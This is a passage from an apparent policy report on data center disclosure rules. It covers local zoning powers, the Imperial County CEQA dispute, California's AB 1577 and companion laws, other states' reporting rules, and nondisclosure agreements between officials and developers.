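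Virginia follows Dillon's rule, which gives localities only the powers the state grants them, so its legislature has had to decide which questions they may ask. Senate Bill 899 would have let localities require water use estimates from proposed data centers and consider water use in rezonings and special use permits. According to VA AWWA, a water industry association, the bill passed the local government committee 7 to 6, with 2 abstentions, but the full Senate defeated it 26 to 13.

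The site assessment law that Virginia did enact lets localities request a water study, except for by-right projects and sites under 100 megawatts. The bill's defeat doesn't prove that localities lacked the power already, since legislators may have opposed it for other reasons. But where even questions about water need a vote of the legislature, it would be risky for a county to assume it could ask about chips.

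Texas counties have even less authority. They generally cannot zone outside a few special areas, although they can regulate matters such as subdivisions, flood risk and septic systems. Tax agreements like Haskell County's are therefore a more important source of information, because a developer has to accept the county's terms to get the tax relief. Texas cities can zone, and *Fort Worth's Data Center Test* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes proposed rules in Fort Worth on setbacks, noise, cooling and the grid.

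The doctrine that zoning regulates the use of land, not the user, also makes it harder for a city or county to ask about owners and tenants. In Dexter v. Town Board of Gates (1975), New York's highest court applied the doctrine to reject a condition that limited a rezoning to the supermarket company Wegmans. By the same reasoning, a city that allows a data center generally can't limit the permit to one company, such as Microsoft, or require a new permit whenever the tenant changes.

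Asking for an occupant's name is different from choosing the occupant. A city needs to know who is responsible for the site and whom to contact about a violation. Naming the owner and operator meets both needs, so a requirement to name every cloud customer would have a much weaker land-use purpose. St. Louis put its tenant disclosure term in the benefits agreement, where the developer's consent gives the city a firmer basis than zoning alone. Zoning law is less of an obstacle to requiring chip counts, because the amount of equipment is at least part of how the owner uses the land.

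State property law can limit outright bans more than it limits disclosure requirements. Tucson's city attorney warned that a ban could lead to claims under an Arizona law that lets owners sue over lost property value. Requiring disclosure of electricity use would probably affect the land's value much less, although constitutional limits on permit conditions could still apply.

### By right in Imperial County

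A dispute in Imperial County, California, shows how much information a developer can avoid disclosing when a project is allowed by right, and how insecure that right can be. In 2017 the county listed data centers as a permitted use in its industrial zones. Lawyer Sebastian Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, wants to build a 330-megawatt data center there, next to a residential neighborhood.

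The company first applied to the neighboring city of Imperial. The city's *Data Center Project Timeline* shows that on August 20, 2025, the city insisted on a zoning amendment and environmental review, and that the company withdrew its application the next day. The company had already turned to the county, which confirmed in September that the zoning allowed the project, according to Rucci's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (2026).

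The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires agencies to study and publish a project's environmental effects before giving it discretionary approval. It exempts ministerial approvals, in which officials only check a plan against fixed standards. Imperial County treated the grading approval and the lot merger, which joined separate parcels into one site, as ministerial. It told residents that a planning commission hearing in December 2025 concerned "a lot merger only". The commission voted 5–2 for the merger, one vote short of the six it needed (Imperial County, 2026). The Board of Supervisors approved the merger in April 2026.

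The City of Imperial had sued over the grading approval, arguing in its *Petition for Writ of Mandate* that a series of ministerial approvals lacked the safeguards the public needed. The Sierra Club joined the case, and in September Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the lot merger (Suzuki, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*, 2026). He found that agencies may not divide "one integrated development into smaller pieces" to avoid review (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review*, 2026). The county now has to prepare an environmental impact report on the whole project. The report should reveal much more about the project's power, water, noise and emissions, although CEQA does not specifically require a list of chips.

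The main legal disagreement is over what the county could have changed. According to Rucci's *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* (2026), the judge's tentative decision accepted that the 2017 zoning was in force and the project needed no conditional use permit. But the judge found that the grading code gives the county discretion, because the county engineer can deny an application, add conditions or refer it to the board. Rucci replies that the engineer may consider only the earthwork, such as slopes, drainage and the water table, and so couldn't make the data center smaller or quieter. If a higher court accepts this, developers on by-right land could avoid California's most detailed public review. If it sides with Judge Anderholt, one discretionary step could subject an entire project to that review. inewsource's *Imperial County approves data center moratorium*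 (2026) reports that other developers in the county claim the same exemption.

A local government can change its rules after allowing a developer to build, but a developer with a vested right can finish the project under the old rules. In California, a developer normally gets that right only after doing substantial work and taking on substantial costs in good-faith reliance on a permit, a rule the state supreme court set out in the Avco case in 1976. Rucci's objections state that the county had issued no grading permit and that no grading had occurred, so a valid zoning change could probably still stop the project. Texas generally fixes the applicable rules when a developer files its first permit application, so a new disclosure condition might not apply to projects already in the queue.

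In June 2026 Imperial County's supervisors unanimously froze data center projects through July (Suzuki 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). Rucci argued in a petition that California allows such a freeze only if approvals would cause a current and immediate threat, and that the county had cited only concerns and potential harms. A court struck down the freeze for lack of evidence of such a threat. By September 22 the county was working on a replacement (Dodd 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Rucci planned to seek a new trial on the environmental ruling and then appeal if necessary, and was also considering other sites.

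The project's water plans changed during the dispute. In February, a post on the website of Rucci's law firm said the facility "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". In June, according to Bot Mutiny, the company sued the local irrigation district for 260 million gallons of river water a year, saying that talks with nearby cities about recycled water had failed. A permit condition could have made the earlier statement binding, but the county had treated the project as needing no such permit.

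### Model laws and the developers' objections

Advocates have drafted terms that cities and counties could adopt before the next application arrives. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends conditional use permits for data centers. It would require applicants to name the companies behind the project, including shell companies and financiers, and to estimate its water and energy use. After approval, the operator would report water and electricity use every month.

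The Model Climate Laws Initiative's *MCLI Model Local Law for Data Centers* responds to requests from mayors. It would allow data centers only in designated districts and by special permit, prohibit NDAs and require a community benefits agreement. Its operating rules are demanding, and one requires all of a site's electricity to come from renewable energy, storage or distributed resources. A council that considers those rules unrealistic could still adopt the disclosure terms without them.

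Some developers can't supply the names because, as AI Now acknowledges, they apply before they have a tenant or end user. AI Now recommends rejecting an application if the developer can't account for the project's expected use of resources. That is reasonable for electricity and water, because the developer has to plan the substation and the cooling anyway. It works less well for chips, because a developer applying two years before opening may not know which model a future tenant will install, and an early answer could be wrong by the time the building opens. Requiring reports when a tenant signs, when the building opens and once a year after that would produce better information.

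Developers also object to rules that apply only to data centers. In his petition, Rucci complains that Imperial County's freeze did not apply to about 225 other industrial uses, including chemical and asphalt plants, and that the same land could hold a computer factory. AI Now suggests that localities worried about this argument regulate "large-load customers" or "high-impact facilities" instead. It warns that other industries might then join the opposition, and that data centers could find ways to stay below the threshold. A general rule for large loads would also be poorly suited to asking about chips, because it would cover facilities such as steel mills that have none to report.

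## What have states made data centers report, and who may see it?

A state legislature has more authority than a county to require reporting, because it writes the enabling acts that give counties their zoning powers and can order a data center to report regardless of its zoning. California did this with AB 1577, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 21, 2026. The law requires operators to tell the state the electrical capacity of their computing equipment. This is a form of hardware disclosure, and it would allow a fair estimate of the number of chips at a site, but the state will publish the figures only as anonymized totals.

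### Two filings

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) reproduces, covers facilities with an electrical capacity of at least 10 megawatts. It requires one filing with the city or county and another with the California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency.

A developer must submit the local filing when applying for a discretionary permit. It must estimate the site's yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours, the electricity generated on site (including by backup generators), and the average and maximum noise at the loudest point on the property line. Cities and counties no longer need their own ordinances to get these numbers. The law also expressly allows them to use the numbers in land-use planning and environmental review, which removes the kind of doubt about local powers that Virginia's localities have had.

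Filing with the state begins when the site first receives power. The operator must report its name and contact details, the site's name, addresses and opening date, the total floor area, the area used for computing equipment, and the expected on-site power generation. The operator must also report the peak capacity it requested from the electric company, which outsiders rarely see.

At least once a year after that, the operator must report the site's maximum load, total energy use, power usage effectiveness (PUE), generator fuel, refrigerants and batteries. It must also report the "installed information technology equipment electrical capacity" in kilowatts, which is the most useful item for counting chips. The operator must break these figures down by month unless the commission decides otherwise.

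New California laws usually take effect on the following January 1, but the commission decides how and when operators file. The only year the law specifies is 2029, when the commission must begin including data center load trends in its main energy report.

The text is also unclear about data centers that are already running. A site must report its address and peak capacity when it receives power, and for existing sites that moment has passed. The commission will probably try to include them anyway, because the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted the state to know how many data centers exist and where they are.

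### From kilowatt-hours to chips

Suppose a permit application estimates that a site will use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average load would be:

876,000,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 100,000 kW = 100 megawatts

This is the average for the whole facility, including cooling. To estimate the number of chips, an analyst needs the IT power at full capacity, which requires assuming a PUE and an average load. At a PUE of 1.2, the computers would use about 83 of the 100 megawatts. If the site draws 60 to 80 percent of its capacity on average, its full IT power is between 104 and 139 megawatts. That is enough for about 50,000 to 67,000 of the newer chips in the earlier comparison, or 85,000 to 114,000 of the older ones. The developer also estimates the average before construction, perhaps before it has a tenant.

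If an operator reported its installed IT capacity, an analyst would no longer have to assume how much power went to cooling or how hard the machines were running. For a reported capacity of 100,000 kilowatts, the same arithmetic would give about 47,900 newer chips or 82,100 older ones. The analyst would still have to work out which chip the data center used.

The monthly figures would also show changes over time, such as a building filling with servers or a replacement of old chips that raised the site's power use. They would not show a replacement that left power use unchanged.

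However, AB 1577 does not define "installed IT capacity." It could mean the rated power of the servers in place or the most power the building can supply to servers. In a half-empty building, the second figure might be twice the first. The number's accuracy as a guide to the hardware will therefore depend on the commission's instructions to operators.

The commission will also be able to check the reports against each other. If an operator reports 876 million kilowatt-hours for a year and a PUE of 1.2, its computers would have used 730 million kilowatt-hours, or 83 megawatts on average. With an installed IT capacity of 110 megawatts, they would have run at about 76 percent of capacity. A result above 100 percent would mean that at least one of the numbers was wrong.

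### Totals for the state, secrecy for the site

The commission must publish the information it receives every year "in an anonymized and aggregated format". A statewide total helps with grid planning, and Epoch AI could compare the total installed IT capacity with its own list of California sites to see how much capacity the list misses. But residents who want to know what a nearby building consumes and researchers trying to locate the chips need facility-level data.

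Totals for small groups of sites can still reveal the capacity of a single site. If the commission published a combined capacity of 300 megawatts for three sites in one county, and two of the operators had already announced 100 and 120 megawatts, anyone could work out that the third had 80. AB 1577 sets no minimum number of sites for a total, so the commission will have to choose one. Larger groups would protect operators better but give the public less detail.

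The law also bars the commission and local agencies from releasing the filings in a way that would reveal "energy consumption data for a specific data center customer", but it does not define "customer". If the word means a company that rents space or computing in the building, an agency could release the total for a site with twenty tenants without revealing what any one of them used. It would have to withhold the total for a site with only one tenant, as many of the largest AI data centers are, because that figure would be the tenant's own consumption.

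The phrase could also mean the data center itself, as a customer of the electric company. In that case, every site's consumption would be secret.

The bill's history supports both readings. The version introduced in January 2026, which appears in Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), protected a "specific utility customer", which clearly included the data center. Legislators later replaced "utility" with "data center", which suggests they wanted a different meaning. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577* (2026), which analyzes the amended bill, still described the protection as covering a utility customer.

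Privacy rules for electric utilities help explain the caution. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1577* (2026), California generally bars utilities from sharing a customer's consumption data without consent unless a law or the utility regulator orders it. The rule is meant to keep others from inferring private habits or business secrets from meter data. A broad reading of AB 1577 would extend similar protection to data that data center operators give the state.

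Even a broad reading covers only consumption, which clearly excludes a site's address and floor area. It arguably excludes installed IT capacity too, because that figure describes what the equipment could draw, not what it used. California's constitution requires narrow readings of laws that limit public access, so a person who requested one site's installed IT capacity would have a reasonable case. The commission could reply that legislators meant it to release only totals, and the operator could claim that the figure is a trade secret. If the request succeeded, AB 1577 would give the public much better hardware data than any permit file does now.

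Some energy figures may become public anyway. AB 1577 does not limit disclosure under other laws, and an environmental impact report normally estimates a project's energy use. A city might have to keep a figure in the AB 1577 filing confidential while publishing a similar one in the impact report.

### Projects and companies the law misses

Under AB 1577, the developer of a by-right project doesn't have to give the city or county an energy estimate, because the project needs no discretionary permit. The developer must still file with the state, but only after the site has power, when residents can no longer influence what gets built. If Imperial County is right that its 330-megawatt project needs only ministerial approvals, AB 1577 would not require the developer to give the county any energy figure before construction.

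Neither filing identifies a data center's tenants or the owners of its chips. The law defines the "owner or operator" as whoever oversees the daily operation of the whole facility, "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment". This definition would work well for a site like Hyperion, where it would identify Meta rather than the majority owner, but badly for a site like Stargate Abilene, where several firms share the roles and the form would name only one.

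The law also exempts publicly owned facilities, publicly funded research and national security facilities, public safety facilities, and utility facilities, including those that telephone, cable and internet companies use to serve the public. It does not specify how much public money makes a research facility "publicly funded". A university supercomputer would probably qualify, and a private laboratory with a government grant might try to claim the exemption.

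The 10-megawatt threshold leaves out sites that could hold thousands of AI chips. At a PUE of 1.2, a site just below it could have 8.3 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 4,000 of the newer chips. AB 1577 also doesn't specify whether neighboring buildings count as one facility. SB 887, an environmental law that Newsom signed on the same day, treats adjacent properties under common control as one. The commission could adopt the same rule. Otherwise, an operator might count each small building on a campus as a separate facility to stay below the threshold.

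AB 1577 requires operators to report but has no penalty clause of its own, and it does not bar a city from approving an application that lacks the estimates.

### The dispute over what the data would reveal

Supporters of AB 1577 mostly wanted better information for officials. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that reviews government operations, was one of the bill's main supporters. It argued that regulators need data on individual sites to plan the grid, assess local effects and divide costs fairly, but recommended that they get this data confidentially.

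The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that state and local officials in California knew very little about how existing data centers operate. It asked legislators to restore the water reporting from the January version of AB 1577, but the enacted law has none. The group expected data centers to add about 2 gigawatts of load in California by 2030 and 4 gigawatts by 2040. Two campuses the size of New Carlisle would need more than 2 gigawatts at full power, so even perfect reporting in California would cover only a modest part of the country's AI hardware.

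In objections quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that monthly reports from every site would be costly and add little to long-term forecasts. It said competitors might obtain the data through records requests, or identify a site by combining the published totals with other information. It also said the reports would together form an operational "fingerprint" that revealed a site's design, technology and workloads, and might help someone attack it.

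Legislators largely accepted the point about frequency. The energy committee's staff also doubted that the commission needed monthly data from every site, and the final law requires reports at least once a year, although operators must normally still supply monthly figures. The staff also objected to the original 500-kilowatt threshold because it could have covered hospitals, government offices and mid-sized businesses, and they saw little evidence that utilities had trouble planning for loads that small. The threshold rose to 10 megawatts as a result.

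The chamber is right that the data would reveal a lot, since Epoch AI estimates the technology in a building from its power and cooling. But some of this information is already public. Air permits list generators, and Oracle has told investors the power capacity of six buildings at Abilene. Confidentiality is easier to justify for monthly load, which could show how a company uses its machines, than for the size of a building's electrical system. Details of fuel and batteries also raise more serious security concerns than a total in megawatts.

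The final law is stricter about trade secrets than the version the committees considered in June. The June version would have let an operator avoid reporting data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. It followed California's energy reporting program for large buildings, where an owner with such an exemption doesn't have to report energy use at all. Under the enacted text, an operator must still submit the data but can tell the commission which information it considers exempt from public release.

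### From one veto to seven laws

A year earlier, Newsom had rejected a much smaller reporting duty. AB 93 would have required data centers to give their water suppliers an estimate of their water use before getting a business license, and a report of actual use when renewing it. He vetoed the bill on October 11, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB93*. He wrote in his veto message that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details on this sector" without first understanding the effects on businesses and their customers, and he stressed the state's position as the center of the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *AB 2469* (2026) reprints the message.

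Another 2025 bill, AB 222, would have required data centers to report their energy use and AI developers to estimate the energy used to run their models. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, so it never reached Newsom.

Local opposition then grew, and cities and counties across California began considering bans and moratoriums, as KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* reported. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1577 and six other data center bills, all listed in Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Two of them, SB 886 and AB 2383, deal mainly with electricity rates and who pays for the grid.

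AB 2619 revives AB 93, the vetoed water bill, and makes it more useful to the public. Under AB 93, the operator would only have had to certify on its license application that it had given the water supplier an estimate, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), the application itself must include the expected water source and the projected use on the maximum day, in the maximum month and in an average year. At renewal, the operator must report the past year's actual use and the type of cooling system. The operator makes all these statements under penalty of perjury.

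AB 2619 applies to data centers of any size and, unlike AB 1577, has no confidentiality clause. When a city receives a license application, the water figures for a named site will therefore fall under the ordinary public records law, which still has exemptions. Knowing the cooling type would help people who estimate computing capacity from satellite images avoid mistakes like Epoch AI's at Fairwater.

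The text also mentions a number of servers, which is unusual in these laws. It defines a "hyperscale" data center as one that has more than 10,000 servers or uses more than 25 megawatts of power. But it doesn't require operators to report which category they belong to, so the definition leads to no disclosure.

The Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *AB 2619* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the bill required operators to report "indirect" water use, meaning the water withdrawn to generate the electricity they consumed. Anyone who knew roughly how much water the power plants used per kilowatt-hour could have estimated a site's electricity use from the reported figure, but legislators removed the requirement.

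AB 2469 partly closes the by-right gap. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026) bars a city or county from approving a "discretionary or ministerial permit" for a new data center until the applicant has supplied a water supply assessment, projected water use and planned efficiency measures. The same condition applies to an expansion that would raise peak water use. From 2028 the applicant must also submit a plan for cutting water use in five levels of drought. Because AB 1577 mentions only discretionary permits, while AB 2469 names both kinds, it is hard to argue that AB 1577's energy filing also covers by-right projects.

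The California State Association of Counties opposed an earlier version of AB 2469 unless it was amended, because the bill would have interfered with local decisions and raised local costs. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected to special reporting rules for one kind of water user. Its concern about fairness was reasonable, but the committee's analysis cites research showing that the ratio of peak to average water use can be at least twice as high for a data center as for other large users. Water suppliers have to build pipes and treatment plants for the peak, so they need more than an average figure.

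SB 887 may have the largest effect on transparency because it concerns environmental review under CEQA, though its reach is uncertain. According to GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), the law bars most data centers from using categorical exemptions, which excuse whole classes of projects from review. Before the bill passed, the law firm Manatt doubted that many large data centers used these exemptions and called the bill's practical effect unclear in *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers*.

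Another provision of SB 887 could matter more: "notwithstanding any other law", it applies CEQA to "the issuance of entitlements" for a data center. An analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 887* notes that CEQA normally doesn't cover ministerial approvals. If courts read "entitlements" to include those approvals, developers of by-right data centers would have to go through environmental review. If courts read the word to mean only discretionary approvals, the provision would change little for a project like the one in Imperial County.

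### Rules in other states

Other states have passed narrower rules. The table compares California's main disclosure laws with rules in Virginia, Texas and Minnesota and with the European Union's reporting scheme.

| Rule | Threshold | What the company reports | Recipient | Public access | Penalty or other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1577, before approval | 10 MW; discretionary permits only | Expected yearly energy, on-site generation, noise | City or county | Limited by the "data center customer" clause | None in the text |
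| California AB 1577, in operation | 10 MW | Operator, address, peak capacity, installed IT capacity, energy, PUE | Energy Commission | Anonymized totals; site data uncertain | None in the text |
| California AB 2469 | None | Water supply and projected use, drought plan, workforce | City or county | Ordinary records law | No permit without the filing |
| California AB 2619 | None | Expected and actual water use, cooling type | City or county; estimate also to water supplier | Ordinary records law | Perjury for knowingly false statements |
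| Virginia site assessment law | 100 MW; rezonings and special use permits | Noise study; other studies if the locality asks | City or county | Planning file and hearing | No approval without the noise study |
| Texas SB 6 | 75 MW | Similar power requests elsewhere in Texas, backup generation | Electric company | No public register | A condition of the grid connection |
| Minnesota HF 16 | Large water users | Water source and expected use, if the state asks | Department of Natural Resources | Ordinary records law | The project still needs a water permit |
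| EU reporting scheme | 500 kW of IT power | IT power, energy, water, waste heat, server capacity | European database | Totals by country and for the EU | Set by each country |

Texas passed SB 6 in 2025 because developers were asking for far more power than they were likely to use. Some requested connections at several sites for the same project, which made demand hard to forecast. The law requires a large customer to tell the utility about similar requests it has made in Texas that could cause it to change or withdraw its plans. This helps the utility separate real projects from speculative ones, but residents don't see the disclosures, and customers don't have to disclose their chips or tenants under the law.

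Minnesota's law, also from 2025, is mainly about water supply. Before a developer applies for a water permit, the state may ask for its maximum daily, maximum monthly and average yearly water use. Virginia's site assessment law produces more public documents because its studies go into the planning file. Neither law requires yearly reports on a data center's equipment.

New Jersey comes closer to California's approach. A state law requires data center operators to report to the Board of Public Utilities twice a year (Nieto-Munoz, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, August 2026). The reports must include total energy use, the energy used for cooling and for computing equipment, peak daily water use, water sources and backup power.

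The separate figure for computing equipment lets an analyst calculate the computers' average load without assuming a PUE. If a site's computers used 438 million kilowatt-hours over half a year, or about 4,380 hours, their average load would be 100 megawatts. The analyst would still have to estimate how far below full capacity the computers ran. The public will benefit only if the board releases figures for individual sites.

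Iowa legislators considered a bill that would have asked what a data center is used for, which few reporting proposals do. HF 2447 would have required a quarterly report giving the data center's name, owner or operator, address, energy use and "nature or purpose", according to the text posted by the Sierra Club (2026). A vague answer such as "cloud computing" might have satisfied the last item. A related text from the Iowa Legislature would have required operators to update their water report at least 60 days before changing operations or technology in a way that made the report out of date.

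Iowa's bill does not appear to have become law. FastDemocracy's *HF 2447* (2026) shows that a House committee approved it in February 2026 and renumbered it HF 2690. In November, News From The States' *Data center policy a ‘ubiquitous’ and ‘pressing’ issue for state lawmakers* (2026) reported that legislators in the 2027 session would need to address the state's role in regulating data centers.

Many other states have considered reporting rules. Caltech's March 2026 survey covers 17 bills in 15 states, and eight of the bills mention peak or maximum water use. As introduced, Colorado's bill would have required operators of new data centers with a peak load above 30 megawatts to report their yearly electricity and water use to the state health department. The department would have compiled the information and put it online. Such a rule could give the public data on individual facilities, but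 only if the department kept each site's figures separate.

The European Union's scheme, which began in 2024, collects more than California's and has a similar limit on publication. It covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, a threshold of the same order of magnitude as the one in AB 1577's first version. Each year operators report their IT power, energy and water use, waste heat, refrigerants, and server and storage capacity to a European database. The public sees totals for each country and for the EU. Separately, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make operators publish basic information about each site, including its owner, floor area and installed power, except where trade secret or confidentiality law protects it. But the 2024 regulation that created the database requires the European Commission and national governments to keep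 the site-level figures they receive confidential.

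## What keeps the information from the public?

California and the European Union collect figures for each site but publish mainly totals. In many American projects, secrecy starts much earlier, with an NDA that limits what officials may say. Exemptions in public records laws determine which documents officials may withhold, and those exemptions can still apply long after the NDA has expired.

### How an NDA works

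A developer, or a shell company acting for it, usually asks local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before it names the company behind the project or the land it wants. The officials promise not to reveal what they learn, typically the company's identity, the site, expected power and water demand, and any tax breaks under discussion. Many agreements also require officials to warn the company when someone requests the records, so that it can object or go to court. Officials who break the agreement risk a lawsuit.

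A contract can't normally override a public records law, which lets anyone see government documents unless an exemption applies. For example, in NCAA v. Associated Press (2009), a Florida appeals court ruled that documents on a college sports association's secure website were public records, even though lawyers for Florida State University had signed a confidentiality agreement to read them. NDAs with governments therefore often allow disclosures that the law requires.

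A public records law gives access only to documents, and usually only to someone who asks for them. It doesn't oblige a county commissioner to answer a neighbor's question, and a nondisclosure agreement has the most effect on that kind of conversation. Residents also have to know what to ask for. If the files use only a code name, a request for everything about Google may turn up nothing.

In some states, a promise of confidentiality helps exempt information from disclosure. Virginia, for example, lets a public body withhold proprietary information that a business provided voluntarily under such a promise, if the public body uses the information to attract or keep businesses. A signed NDA is good evidence of the promise.

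Open meetings laws normally require a council to deliberate and vote in public whenever a quorum is present, even if members have signed NDAs, but a developer can still brief them one at a time. Many states also allow closed sessions about a company considering a move to the area, although the binding vote must be public. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, a state-created development board approved a data center deal with little discussion at a public meeting in April 2026. Every board member had signed an NDA, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*.

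### How common the agreements are

The best count of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) between localities and data center companies comes from Virginia. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, requested records from every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one such NDA, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

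Bonds and Newby counted 31 localities, though Michigan Public describes them as projects. A county with an NDA for only one of its dozen projects counts the same as a county with an NDA for every project, so the share of projects under an NDA could be well above or below 80 percent. Bonds told FXBG Advance, a local news outlet, that NDAs are common in economic development but more concerning when one project could use as much energy as a whole county.

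In Louisiana, reporters from the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations used records requests to obtain at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024. The NDAs show that the practice is routine there, but they can't be compared with the Virginia figure because they cover all kinds of projects and the reporters don't say how many projects had no NDA.

Researchers could make both counts because the NDAs are themselves public records. Someone who suspects a hidden project can start by requesting any that the county has signed, since even a heavily redacted one may show a date and a code name.

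### Project Loon

Planning for a data center in Hermantown, a suburb of Duluth, Minnesota, was under way from 2023. Early planning documents called the project "Project Loon". Three commissioners of St. Louis County, which includes Hermantown, signed nondisclosure agreements. Another commissioner, Ashley Grimm, was shocked to hear that colleagues had known about the project six months before the public did, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?*.

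Residents learned in September 2025 that Project Loon was a data center. Much of the detail came from hundreds of pages of correspondence among consultants, city staff and elected officials, some of it more than a year old, which the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy obtained through a request under the state's records law. The plans covered over 200 acres and 1.8 million square feet of buildings. When the project reached the permitting stage, its power use, its water use and the name of the company were still secret.

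The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, later identified the company as Google, according to *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* (Minnesota Women's Press, March 2026). Residents knew the buildings' floor area months before they knew the company's name. Grimm told legislators that the NDAs gave Google up to five years to lobby for the project without the public present. Five years is probably the length of the agreements, since the project had been under way for about two years when residents found out about it. The center that requested the records and CURE, a group that campaigned against NDAs, helped fund the Women's Press coverage, but the Reformer separately reported much of the same story.

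Grimm proposed that the county forbid commissioners from signing NDAs for large data centers. Her colleagues rejected the idea at a packed meeting with no time set aside for public comment.

Meta's data center in Rosemount, a suburb of Minneapolis and St. Paul, appeared in early documents as "Project Bigfoot". State Senator Erin Maye Quade recalled that a company employee attended public meetings and wrote to officials under the name "Ken Confidential".

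### The case for confidentiality

Land prices are a good reason for some secrecy. A data center campus may need dozens of adjoining parcels, and owners who know that Google is the buyer will ask for a higher price. The last owner to sell can ask for the most. Once the developer has bought the land or signed options to buy it, this reason no longer applies.

Companies also want to study several sites without alerting competitors. St. Louis County defended its NDA on this ground. It added that it needed the agreement to receive proprietary information and that the public would have a say if the developer went ahead. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, said NDAs let the agency bring more people into the talks, because companies are more willing to share information with officials who have signed.

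Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer in Rapides Parish, said NDAs also help prevent insider trading. His company's shares trade publicly, so an unannounced campus is inside information, and officials who don't know the rules could break the law by accident. He added that he would love to do without NDAs because "it just feels sneaky to people".

All of these reasons eventually stop applying, but the agreements often last longer. In North Dakota, Applied Digital says its NDA lasted about six weeks, while it decided whether a project was viable, and ended when permitting began. In Louisiana, state officials signed NDAs with the company in December 2024, and the state announced the project in May 2026, after the local board had approved it. Residents of the nearby town of Boyce couldn't comment on the $3.6 billion campus until the deal was done. At a town hall in June,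 officials and company representatives told them that an environmental study had found negligible effects, but that they wouldn't release it.

An NDA keeps one county's offer from rival counties, which may help that county win the project. But this bargaining argument is weaker when every county signs, because only the developer then knows all the offers. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, says this gives developers an edge as they move from place to place looking for the best deal.

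Bourgeois told reporters that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen". But West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data center even though its president, Kenny Havard, declined to use NDAs. The parish posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed contract on its website. Havard would accept an NDA for truly proprietary information, but not for land sales or tax incentives. This is only one project, and other companies might not accept those terms, though Microsoft has pledged to stop requiring NDAs from local governments, according to Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

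Kathryn Hoffman, who runs the Minnesota environmental center, can imagine city staff having to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but she thinks one with an elected official can easily become a cover for secret lobbying. Her suggested compromise would let staff check a company's finances or electrical plans while leaving the council free to talk to voters.

### Attempts to ban NDAs

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data center NDAs, but only Delaware's had passed by late August 2026 (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Business groups opposed the bills in several states.

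Delaware's SB 312 bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing nondisclosure agreements that would keep information about a planned or existing large data center from the public. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) defines a large data center as one that uses, or can use, at least 100 megawatts. The Senate passed the bill 20–0 and the House 37–3 (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a session summary updated on September 16, lists it as signed by the governor but gives no date. The bill was not among the four energy bills in the Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026), which covers an August signing event.

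Large projects below the threshold could still be kept secret. At a PUE of 1.2, a site just under 100 megawatts could hold about 40,000 of the newer chips in the earlier comparison. The official summary also describes only a ban on agreements and mentions no duty to publish, so residents would still have to ask for information, and officials could still claim exemptions.

Florida's SB 484, which the governor approved on May 7, 2026, doesn't ban NDAs between agencies and data center developers and allows a year of secrecy, as Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported. FSU College of Law's *Public Records and Data Center Development* instead describes it as restricting these NDAs. A committee version of the bill, Florida Senate's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), prohibited them, made them void and set civil penalties. The House removed the ban on local NDAs in the last week of the session,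 the Miami Herald reported, and the final text, Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), contains no ban at all.

The final law shortens one kind of secrecy for data centers. In Florida, a company can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential, provided it asks before signing an incentive agreement. The information is then exempt from the records law for 12 months, or until someone discloses it. Other businesses can get an extension of up to 12 months, but data centers haven't been able to since July 1, 2026, so their plans can stay exempt for only 12 months instead of up to 24. Because the exemption is in a statute, a company doesn't need an NDA to benefit from it.

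SB 484 also makes some water permitting more public. A data center with an expected peak load of at least 50 megawatts must have a hearing before it can get a state permit to take water. If it wants 100,000 gallons a day or more, its application must list every source and amount. But a developer that buys water from a city utility may not need this permit, so the hearing requirement will miss some of the largest sites.

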